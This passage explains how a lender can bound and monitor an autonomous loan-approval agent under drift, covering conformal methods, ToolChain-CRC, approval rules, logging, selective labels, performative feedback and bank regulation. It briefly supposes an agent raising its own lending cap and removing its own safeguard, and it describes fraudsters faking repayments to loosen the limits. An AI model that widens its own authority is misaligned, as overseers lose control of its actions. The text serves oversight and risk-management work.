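Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.02, each miss lowers the level by 0.018 and each hit raises it by 0.002. If the level starts at 0.10 and five of the next twenty outcomes are misses, it ends at 0.10 − 5 × 0.018 + 15 × 0.002 = 0.04. The next range leaves out only the largest 4% of past errors, so it is wider.

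This simple rule has a guarantee that holds for any data at all. The proof takes three steps:

1. If the level falls below 0, the range becomes unlimited. The next outcome cannot miss, so the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the range is empty, the next outcome must miss, and the level falls. Each update moves the level by less than 0.02, so it always stays between −0.02 and 1.02.
2. Adding up T updates gives: last level − first level = step × T × (target − average miss rate).
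3. Starting from 0.10, the level can never move by more than 0.92. The average miss rate must therefore lie within 0.92 ÷ (0.02 × T) of the target.

After 1,000 outcomes the bound is 0.046, so the average miss rate is between 5.4% and 14.6%. A lender that makes one forecast a month would need 83 years to collect 1,000 outcomes. After a year its bound would be 3.8, which rules nothing out because a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

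The guarantee covers only the long-run average, not any particular month, such as the month of a crash. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee for this reason. From a level of 0.10, the method can miss six times in a row before its range becomes unlimited, or 17 times if a long calm period has raised the level to 0.30. The unlimited range keeps the average on target, but it includes every possible number of defaults, so the lender can't use it to set a cap and should treat it as a reason to stop the agent.

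Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 US stocks. Each day they refitted a standard volatility model on the last five years of data, aiming for 90% coverage. A version with a fixed level failed clearly on four of the stocks, among them Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive version stayed close to 90% on all 12. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so missing every day of one month would have lowered the figure for that window by only about four percentage points.

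Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility, so that errors in calm and turbulent periods were similar in size. When they used raw errors instead, coverage swung much further from 90%. A lender whose loan volume changes should likewise record errors relative to the number of defaults it expected.

Choosing the step size involves the same compromise as damping a correction. Under a simplified model of drift, Gibbs and Candès found that the best step is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal level between outcomes. If that average change is 0.0002, the best step is 0.02. Nobody can observe the ideal level, so this is only a rough guide. They used 0.005 in their experiments, which gives steadier ranges but a much looser guarantee, about 0.18 after 1,000 outcomes.

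The method also needs each outcome before the next forecast. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem. The hypothetical lender would keep issuing ranges of the old width until its late outcomes arrived.

### Faster corrections and other kinds of loss

Adaptive conformal inference can run out of past errors to draw on. After the lender's real drift, even a range based on its largest calm-month error would usually be too narrow. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani proposed in 2023, adjusts the width of the range directly. It borrows the design of the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed steady, and has three parts:

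- The proportional part widens the range after a miss and narrows it after a hit. Suppose a miss adds 4.5 defaults on each side and a hit removes 0.5. Four misses in a row widen the lender's range from 38 ± 10 to 38 ± 28, which would contain about 90% of monthly counts after the real drift.
- The integral part adds a further correction when misses have built up beyond the target for some time.
- The third part replaces the usual derivative term with a forecast of the next error, so it can widen the range before a predictable rise, such as the one after Christmas.

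The guarantee is again a long-run average that depends on outcomes arriving.

Many safety bounds limit a loss instead of the width of a range. Conformal risk control covers these. The operator scores each past case with a loss between 0 and 1 and chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies

(1 + total loss on past cases) ÷ (number of past cases + 1) ≤ target

Adding the 1 amounts to assuming that the next case will be the worst possible. The expected loss on the next case is at most the target if past and future cases are exchangeable and loosening the threshold never reduces the loss.

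For the invented lender, the threshold is the highest predicted risk that the agent may approve alone, and each approved loan that defaults counts as a loss of 1. Approving both groups gives 39 ÷ 1,001, or 3.9%, and approving only group A gives 1.5%. The agent may therefore approve everyone if the target is 5%, but only group A if the target is 3%. After the real drift, a lender still setting its threshold from the old loans and the 5% target would approve everyone and have a loss rate of 5.7%.

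### ToolChain-CRC

An agent that retrieves documents and calls tools can go wrong long before it gives an answer. If the lender's agent uses an outdated interest rate, its final decision may still look reasonable. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore apply conformal risk control to the whole run, from the request to the answer:

1. Score the risk of each step between 0 and 1, for example by checking whether a retrieved document supports the answer.
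2. Combine the scores as 1 minus the product of (1 − score) over all steps. Three steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give 0.32.
3. Take past runs that someone has audited for failures, and use the rule above to choose the highest combined score at which the agent may act alone.
4. In a new run with a higher score, make the agent search again, use a safer tool, decline or hand the case to a person.

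An operator can also monitor risk with an alarm that is updated after every step. The alarm is a number that starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a factor whose average is at most 1 while the risk is acceptable. If the agent is stopped when the number reaches 20, the chance of ever stopping it needlessly is at most 5%. The alarm requires a measure of risk that is available immediately, such as whether a tool's output fails a check, so loan outcomes that arrive late would not be suitable.

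To cope with drift, Opoku and Banahene give past runs more weight the more they resemble current ones. They then report how much evidence is left:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If 1,000 past runs all have the same weight, the result is 1,000. If only 100 of them resemble the current runs and share all the weight equally, it is 100. A second figure, the drift margin, estimates how far the true risk could exceed the target:

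drift margin = L × D + √(ln(m ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × effective sample size))

D is the distance between current runs and the weighted past runs, and L is an estimate of how much the failure rate can change per unit of distance. The last term allows for chance error, where m is the number of thresholds tried and δ is the accepted probability of a larger error.

The margin is based on the assumption that runs that look alike carry similar risk, so, like detectors that use only inputs, it misses real drift. After the rate rise, D is still 0 for the invented lender and the effective sample size stays high. A lender can use the margin to detect unfamiliar applicants or tools, but not to detect that familiar applicants have become riskier.

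Opoku and Banahene's most realistic test used an agent that retrieved passages from a public set of reading-comprehension questions and sometimes called a counting tool. The agent didn't use a commercial language model. Halfway through, they made retrieval and tool use much harder. The target risk was 0.08. After the change, the risk was 0.355 with a rule that checked only final answers and 0.229 with a rule that scored whole runs but did not adapt. With ToolChain-CRC it was 0.055, but ToolChain-CRC stopped the agent from answering alone in 86.4% of tasks.

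Opoku and Banahene define risk as the share of all tasks in which the agent acts alone and fails, so a task it hands over adds nothing to the risk. If the reported figure follows that definition, the agent acted alone in only 13.6% of tasks and failed while doing so in 5.5% of all tasks, which means about 40% of its unsupervised answers were failures. An operator who wants most unsupervised answers to be right also needs to set a target for the failure rate among those answers.

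Adapting to drift added little in the other tests. On a simpler retrieval task with the same public questions, ToolChain-CRC and the fixed whole-run rule both had a risk of about zero and intervened about equally often (68.6% and 68.4%). Most of the gain there came from scoring the whole run. The fixed rule exceeded the target only in the live test.

The formal guarantee was also too weak to explain the good results. The live test had an average effective sample size of about 321. With 50 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of error, the allowance for chance is 0.10, which already exceeds the whole target. In a separate check, the median drift margin after the change was 0.675, so the bound on risk would be about 0.76. The measured risk was 0.003, but the agent acted alone in only 2.3% of those tasks. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as a warning to collect new data or intervene more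 often, and don't claim it certifies safety.

### Rules for tightening and loosening

If a lender recalculates its cap every month, the cap will move even when nothing has changed. A calm month may easily produce 32 defaults instead of 38, which would put the cap at about $121 million, or 44, which would put it at about $91 million.

A lender should lower its cap on loans quickly and raise it slowly, because it cannot take back loans it made under a cap that was too high. If the cap is too low, the lender loses some profit, but only until it raises the cap.

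One simple rule is to set the cap at the lowest of the last three monthly calculations. A bad month lowers the cap at once, and the cap can rise only after three good months. In calm conditions, this rule would set the invented lender's cap at about $93 million on average, about a tenth below the $104 million for a single typical month. After a strained period, the cap would take about seven months to recover fully, because four months pass before the first good outcomes arrive. A larger lender would lose a smaller share of its lending capacity under this rule, because its estimates vary less by chance.

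If the agent has stopped lending to a group entirely, the lender has to allow a small number of trial loans, with their own loss budget, to collect repayment outcomes that could justify loosening the bounds.

Some limits should not depend on current estimates. Suppose the lender would fail if it lost more than $9 million on one month's loans, and the worst default rate it considers possible is 15%. Its hard limit is then $9 million ÷ (60% × 15%), or $100 million. Even if several excellent months raise the calculated cap to $121 million, the agent can't lend more than $100 million. This protects the lender against an error that affects every estimate at once, for example when a payment holiday hides defaults.

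The lender also has to name who can make each change. The table gives a possible arrangement for the invented lender.

| Change | What has to happen first | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap or refer more cases | The calculated cap falls, or a drift detector raises an alarm | Software applies it at once and informs the credit officer |
| Raise the cap, up to the hard limit | Three months of outcomes support it | A risk officer who does not run the agent |
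| Restart after a stop | Staff have found the cause and tested the repair | The credit officer and the risk officer together |
| Raise the hard limit | The lender has more capital to absorb losses | The board |
| Return to the previous model version | The new version shows a serious fault | The operator on duty, without waiting for a meeting |

The agent is not listed in the last column. If it could raise its own cap, an error in its model could lead it to remove the protection against that error.

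### What an update invalidates

Evidence that an agent is safe applies to the version tested. Wang and colleagues argue that a successful adaptation does not show that the agent is still safe after the update, and they list the evidence that each kind of change can invalidate. The last column applies their list to lending.

| What changes | Evidence it can invalidate | Example for the invented lender |
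|---|---|---|
| The encoder, which turns raw data into the model's internal description | Calibration | A new way of coding incomes makes the old correction of predicted risks wrong |
| The part that predicts what happens next | Uncertainty margins, and filters that depend on its predictions | The recorded errors of the old default model no longer give valid ranges for the new one |
| The cost that the system tries to keep low | The ranking of possible actions | If lenders recover less from defaulters and the loss on default rises from 60% to 70%, the $104 million cap falls to about $89 million |
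| Sensors or software | Limits on reaction time | A slower data feed means that a stop takes effect too late |

An update can also widen an agent's authority even if its limits stay the same. Suppose the lender refers every applicant with a predicted risk above 5% to a person, so staff review all 300 borrowers in group B each month under the old model. A more accurate model then puts the risk at 4% for 200 of them and 16% for the other 100. The agent now approves 900 loans a month on its own instead of 700, and 22 of them default instead of 14. No one has decided that the agent should approve 200 more loans a month without review.

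Wang and colleagues recommend testing an update before release on a fixed set of ordinary and difficult cases. The tests should check its predictions, its calibration and how it ranks costs. The operator then runs the update in shadow mode, where it makes predictions without acting on them, or gives it a small share of real cases. If problems appear, the operator can freeze learning, return to the earlier version, restrict what the agent may do or require human review.

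A lender needs both stages, but they produce different evidence. If the new version handles 50 loans a month, about two would default in a calm economy and about three in a strained one, so the trial cannot show whether the probabilities are right. It can reveal software faults, an unusual number of referrals or decisions that staff consider absurd. The lender can get new evidence on calibration by running the new model on stored applications whose outcomes it already knows, provided it did not train the model on them. This also gives the lender a new record of errors for conformal ranges.

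Returning to an old version can also be unsafe. The economy may have changed since the lender tested that version, and the lender has to restore its cap, thresholds and corrections along with the model. If the lender restored the old model but kept the new one's probability correction, neither version's evidence would apply to the combination.

Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence that anyone can automatically recertify a world model that keeps changing. They also found no benchmark that combines repeated releases and rollback with measurements of predictions, physical harm and timely intervention. For now, operators have to plan for people to renew the evidence for certification, which limits how often they can update a model that acts with little supervision.

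### Revising bounds when the evidence changes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to keep risk estimates current. They did not agree on how often to update, but generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed calendar alone is not enough, for the same reasons that count against retraining on a fixed schedule. Their conclusions are expert opinion, not test results, and concern catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the argument for updating when the evidence changes also applies to a loan cap.

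Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the assumptions behind each part of a risk estimate, with the evidence for each one and how much confidence it deserves. When new information arrives, the people maintaining the estimate can then find the assumptions it affects. The invented lender's cap would need at least these entries:

- The share lost on default is 60%. Revise it when debt collectors' recoveries fall.
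- The latest outcomes represent current borrowers. Revise the cap when the mix of applicants changes or more borrowers miss their first payment.
- Borrowers default largely independently. Revise this when a large local employer closes or unemployment rises sharply.
- Outcomes arrive within four months. Revise this when a payment holiday begins, since low default counts then stop being good news.

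The lender can find in advance which entries deserve the closest attention by changing each one and recalculating the cap. Raising the loss on default from 60% to 70% lowers the cap by about 14%. Raising the observed default rate from 3.8% to 5.7% lowers it by about 30%.

The workshop participants also thought different uses of a risk estimate call for different evidence. They favoured cautious upper estimates for setting a limit, while a rough estimate may be enough to decide which problem to work on first. They warned against letting one organisation both help build a risk model and audit it. At a small lender, the team running the agent could calculate the cap and someone outside the team could check the calculation.

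A review date is still useful as a backstop. If the data feed that should trigger a revision fails, the lender gets no sign that anything has changed, and the old cap stays in force. The lender could instead set the cap to fall to a lower level after, say, six months unless someone renews it.

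## Building the monitoring and feedback loop

A lender can correct its agent only if it knows what the agent predicted, what it did and how each loan turned out. These facts arrive months apart and often sit in different systems. A monitoring loop is the set of records, reports and procedures for combining these facts and using them to correct the agent.

### Logging each decision

Software should log each decision as the agent makes it, because nobody can reliably recreate the details later. Credit files change, vendors replace models and staff adjust limits. The table shows one log entry from the invented lender after its real drift, when it has corrected its probabilities and normally declines group B.

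| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Application number and time | 20417, 3 September, 10:42 |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them, with their dates | Group B, from a credit file dated 1 September |
| Versions in use | Default model 4, probability correction 7, limits 12 |
| Predicted risk | 8% before correction, 11.7% after it |
| What the ordinary rule required | Decline, because 11.7% is above the 9.1% limit |
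| What the agent did, and why | Approved the loan as part of a random trial that accepts 10% of such applicants |
| Terms, and any change by staff | $100,000 over three years, no change |
| Outcome, and the date the lender learned it | Empty for now |

If the credit bureau later corrects an error in the file, the log should keep the wrong value, since the agent acted on it. The version numbers have to point to stored copies that still run. For a language-model agent, the log also needs the full prompt, the documents and tool results the agent received, the vendor's model version, and the reply, because a second run might not reproduce it.

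The lender can test its log each month by using it to rerun the default model on 20 old decisions. If the model gives a different probability from the one on record, something is missing from the log.

The log should include each prediction, even when staff could recalculate it. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues on when past data can reveal whether a prediction influenced the outcome. They stress that detecting this influence requires a record of the predictions.

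### Joining decisions to outcomes

Months later, software matches each logged decision to its outcome by application number. By then, a loan may have defaulted or stayed in good standing for the full observation period, or its outcome may still be unknown. Reports must not count loans with unknown outcomes as repaid.

Errors in matching loans to their outcomes can hide drift. Suppose the lender's collections department gives overdue loans new account numbers, so 10 of the 57 defaults after the real drift can't be matched to the original loans. If the lender counts unmatched loans as repaid, its report shows 47 defaults, too few to trigger an alarm set at 51. The lender should therefore report the number of missing outcomes next to every default rate.

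It should also record which definition of default it used. If the lender starts counting borrowers as in default after 60 days without payment instead of 90, the recorded default rate will jump even though borrowers' behavior hasn't changed.

### Reports and alarms

With a four-month label delay, a report at the end of August combines data on August's applicants with the outcomes of April's loans. Each figure needs its own date, or a reader may mistake a low default rate for evidence about current lending. For each group and model version, the report should give the number of loans, the predicted and actual default rates, and the results of any drift detectors the lender uses.

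Each alarm should go to one named person, with a deputy and a deadline. The lender might send an alarm about a rise in missing outcomes to a data engineer, and one about a gap between predicted and actual default rates to the credit officer. The lender also needs to decide what the software does if nobody answers in time. It could, for example, refer more applications to staff. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

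The owner should record what caused each alarm. After a few years, the lender can calculate how often its detectors raise false alarms on its own data.

### Testing and releasing a replacement

A replacement model can first run in shadow mode, where it scores live applications alongside the current model but doesn't decide any. Within days, the lender can see whether the new model receives all its inputs, how fast it responds and how many decisions it would change. Once outcomes arrive, it can check both models' predictions against them on the same loans.

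Like a test on past loans, a parallel test can't show how the new model would perform on applicants the current model rejects. It also can't show how borrowers would react to the new model's decisions. To learn either, the lender has to let the new model decide some cases.

The lender should assign these cases at random, and by applicant, so that nobody can keep reapplying until they get the more generous version. It should compare the new version with the old one over the same weeks, because a comparison with last year would mix the effect of the model with that of the economy.

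The share of cases given to the new version affects both how long a trial takes and how much harm it can do. Suppose the new version's loans default at 5.7% and the old version's at 3.8%. If the new version makes 5% of the invented lender's 1,000 monthly loans, the difference will typically take about a year of loans to reach two standard errors. If it makes half the loans, the difference will take two months. The lender learns each outcome four months late and keeps using the new version while it waits, so the small trial would lead to about 15 extra defaults over 16 months, and the large one 57 over six months. Early signs such as missed first payments would shorten both trials. A cautious lender would begin with 5% and widen the trial only when those signs look normal.

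If the new version fails, the lender can return to the old one within minutes, provided the old version has kept scoring applications in the background with its own limits and probability correction. A rollback changes only future decisions. Loans the new version approved stay on the books and in the training data, so the lender needs the version number in the log to find them. The lender should also rehearse the rollback.

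### Refused loans have no outcomes

An agent's decisions affect which outcomes a lender can record, even if its records are perfect. After the real drift, the hypothetical lender loses money on group B and stops lending to it. Only the 700 loans in group A remain, with 21 defaults, so the overall default rate drops to 3%, below the 3.8% before interest rates rose. The report shows an improvement, but without new loans to group B, it can never show whether that group has recovered.

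Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases receive an outcome. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two common responses in lending. Some lenders train only on approved applicants and treat them as if they represented all applicants. Others use "reject inference", which fills in estimated outcomes for the people they refused.

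Adding estimated outcomes to the training data helps only in moderation. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), the most accurate credit models used only about 3% or 9% of the estimates, depending on the measure of accuracy. Adding more made the training data more like the full set of applicants, but errors in the estimates made the models worse.

Sometimes there is almost no data to base an estimate on. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, a US lending platform, of which 53,367 became loans. None of the roughly 181,000 applicants with a credit score below 660 or the roughly 23,000 with no standard score received a loan. So for more than half of all applications, the data contain no loan to anyone in the same score range.

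Retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which every applicant would repay. One in ten has a favourable mark on their record and the rest have an unfavourable one. The model has a single weight, which sets how much the mark counts, and any weight above zero makes it accept only people with the favourable mark. All of them repay, so retraining on their outcomes alone raises the weight to the highest value allowed. If outcomes for everyone had been available, the best permitted weight would have been zero.

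Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities, based on similar people whom earlier models accepted, and training against the worst case in that range. In a simulation of lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this came closer than any rival method to the model they would have trained if they had known every applicant's outcome. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped on its own. But to use the method, a lender must know how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. A lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn this from accepted loans alone, so Valdrighi and colleagues also test an estimate from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

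Approving some borrowers at random is the most direct repair. With the payoffs used earlier, the invented lender loses 96 units a month if it lends to all 300 borrowers in group B under strained conditions. If it approves a random 10%, it makes 30 loans a month and expects to lose 9.6 units. Over a year, this costs about 115 units and produces 360 outcomes. The lender would expect 43 defaults if conditions are still strained and 29 if they are calm, a gap of more than two standard errors. Lending to all of group B earns 36 units a month in calm conditions, so the trial recovers its cost if it lets the lender resume normal lending a little over three months sooner.

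The lender also has to weight these loans correctly. After the real drift, about 3.4% of its 730 loans would default. To estimate the rate among everyone who applied, the lender must count each trial loan ten times, because each one represents ten applicants. This gives the true rate of 5.7%. The calculation requires the approval chance recorded in the log, and the large weights make the estimate noisier.

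*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes an online lending platform that approved every application for three weeks, after previously approving only about 37% of first applications. The experiment gave the platform repayment data on all kinds of applicants. But because three weeks of loans represent a single set of economic conditions, a lender worried about drift gets more from a small trial that runs continuously.

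This problem is easier for trading agents, because they can see the price after they decline a trade. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses these prices to check rejected trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. The prices don't show exactly what a trade would have earned, because the order itself might have moved the market.

### Predictions that change outcomes

Data on approved loans can also be misleading. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The paper calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. The problem resembles the Lucas critique, except that the changing policy is the lender's own.

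Suppose the invented lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to group B's default rate. After the real drift, group B defaults at 12% while the model predicts 8%. Of those 12 points, 4 come from the lender's pricing and 8 from everything else. The lender retrains its model, which now predicts 12%, and charges group B more. Defaults rise to 14%. Repeating this cycle raises them to 15%, then 15.5%, and the rate approaches 16%. The reports show several rounds of real drift, although the economy changed only once.

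At 16% the process stops, because a prediction of 16% produces a default rate of 16%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining always reaches a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times as much.
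- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A larger γ keeps the best model from moving far when the data change a little.

Retraining settles if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most this number. In the loan example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to 16%. If each percentage point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, the condition would fail. Starting from the same 12%, the default rate would rise to 16.8%, then to about 22.6%, and keep climbing.

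If any of the three requirements is not met, retraining may never settle, though it can still settle in some cases. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 borrowers, who could make themselves look safer by changing three of their ten recorded facts, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining diverged when borrowers responded strongly. When they responded weakly, it settled within a few rounds, even at some settings that did not meet the condition.

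The theorem has two important limits for a lender. First, a stable model is accurate about the conditions it helps to create, but those conditions may be bad. In the example, the lender ends up with correct predictions and twice as many defaults in group B as before the rate rise. Second, the theorem assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the lender uses it, which excludes any drift that the model doesn't cause.

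Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong. The outcome must have some part that doesn't depend on the model, and training must include a penalty on large predictions. For squared error, the new prediction is

new prediction = (independent part + feedback × old prediction) ÷ (1 + penalty)

The prediction settles if the absolute value of the feedback is less than 1 + penalty. In the case that diverged, the feedback is 1.2 and the part of the default rate that doesn't depend on the prediction is 2.4%. With a penalty of 0.4, the prediction settles at 12%. But the default rate is then 2.4% + 1.2 × 12%, or 16.8%, so the model is stable and badly calibrated. The penalty preserves the ranking of borrowers by risk but not their default probabilities, so a lender that needs probabilities would have to correct them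 afterwards.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining without a penalty. In the milder example, the prediction rises from 8% to 12% and then to 14%. The second step is half the first, so the feedback is 0.5, and the lender can calculate the stable prediction of 16% without further retraining. Hardt points out that the ratio of the steps no longer isolates the feedback when the environment also drifts, and a lender in a changing economy would have this problem.

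A lender could measure the feedback more reliably by experiment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes replacing some predictions with random ones and testing whether outcomes differ. Randomly approving or refusing loans would be costly, but small random changes to interest rates could show how much pricing affects default.

Recent tests mostly combine real data with simulated reactions. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), a simulated school decides whom to help based partly on a model's predictions of which students will do well, and the help changes the results. After one retraining, the uncertainty ranges were about right for that round's model but contained the model that retraining eventually settles on much less often than they should have. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same number determines both whether retraining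 settles and whether valid prediction ranges are achievable. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses real data on assignments to job training to illustrate a trade-off in which the more a model changes the world, the less its operators can learn about the world from the results. None of these studies shows how strong the effect is for a typical lender.

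### Similar agents and manipulated feedback

If many lenders use similar models, they tend to make the same errors. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, almost no good applicant is refused by all ten. If all ten use the same model, one good applicant in ten can't get a loan from any of them. The lenders also lose a way to discover the mistake, because a credit bureau can normally tell a lender whether someone it refused went on to repay another lender, and in this case no other lender has made the loan.

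Similar agents can also bring about what they predict. If all ten raise their estimates for group B in the same month and stop lending, borrowers who planned to replace an old loan with a new one may default, which seems to confirm the estimates. A trial at one lender wouldn't reveal this effect, because it appears only when many lenders act together. When many people act on a prediction, they can also make it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app recommending the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

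People may also change the data on purpose. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, borrowers altered their recorded facts without becoming more likely to repay. A similar credit simulation in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that retraining can reduce the damage, because the model learns to rely less on facts that people can easily change.

False outcomes may be more dangerous than false inputs, because the lender uses outcomes to check everything else. Suppose fraudsters take out 100 small loans as members of group B after the real drift and repay them all. The group now has 36 defaults among 400 loans, so its default rate appears to fall from 12% to 9.0%, just below the 9.1% limit. The agent starts approving group B again, and the fraudsters apply for large loans. If their small loans were $1,000 each and the group's other loans were $100,000 each, also measuring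 defaults by value would have shown a rate of almost 12%. The lender can make such attacks harder by limiting how much any new source of applicants counts towards an estimate, and by having a person review any evidence that would loosen a limit.

### What practitioners find hard

The March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues draws on three 2025 workshops and a review of 87 papers, and sorts monitoring into six categories. The last column shows how they apply to the invented lender.

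| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Predicted and actual default rates agree |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? | The interest-rate feed arrives on time |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, with good outputs? | Staff understand why the agent refers a case to them |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Fraudsters can't buy a good record with small loans |
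| Compliance | Does it follow laws and internal rules? | Refused applicants receive the explanations the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | A whole town doesn't lose access to credit |

Drift comes under functionality. Participants found it hard to tell when a model had become stale, to set a performance baseline and to decide how large a deviation should trigger action. They also lacked good data on correct outcomes, which Dolin and colleagues, in a paper included in the review, describe as often late, costly or unavailable. Long-term tracking needs extra logging and patience, and companies whose systems run on many separate computers struggle to combine their logs. Logs can also expose private information.

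One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. Effective intervention can make correct alarms look false. If the invented lender stops lending to group B as soon as more borrowers miss their first payment, the defaults that would have confirmed the alarm never occur. A small random trial that continues during an alarm would provide the comparison needed to check it.

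Rao and colleagues leave basic questions open, including who should monitor a system, who should repair it and how often to check it. They focus on generative AI and don't test any remedies. Their evidence consists of workshop comments and passages from published papers, so it shows which problems exist but not how common they are. They report more than 250 participants, but their attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

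### Current rules

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 (2011), with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance describes much of the loop above as sound practice, including comparing predictions with outcomes, continuing to monitor as markets and customers change, and naming the people responsible for each stage. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

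The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also ask each bank to consider risks that its own models share, such as common data or assumptions, but this doesn't cover a market in which many banks use the same vendor.

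SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. So it covers a conventional model that predicts loan defaults, but not a language-model agent that approves loans. The guidance doesn't define "agentic", so it is less clear whether it covers a conventional model that makes loans without human approval. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from another US bank regulator, issues the same guidance and withdraws several older documents, including one from 1997 on credit-scoring models. It says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

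The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 72, the company that provides such a system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The Act also requires automatic logs, which companies must normally keep for at least six months. Six months is long enough for the hypothetical lender to see its first outcomes, but too short to reconstruct a decision on a three-year loan that fails in its second year.

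Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a model that stays fixed between occasional retrainings, although its refusals distort the next training set in the same way.

These duties do not yet apply to lenders. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

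The UK relies on supervision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which set out its expectations for banks in a statement called SS1/23 that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They should keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them and make a senior manager accountable for the whole system. The statement isn't law either, but the regulator expects banks to assess themselves against it and correct any shortfalls, and it doesn't exclude AI. If one of these banks let a language model approve loans, it would therefore have to explain how it controls the model, whereas SR 26-2 wouldn't cover a US bank doing the same.
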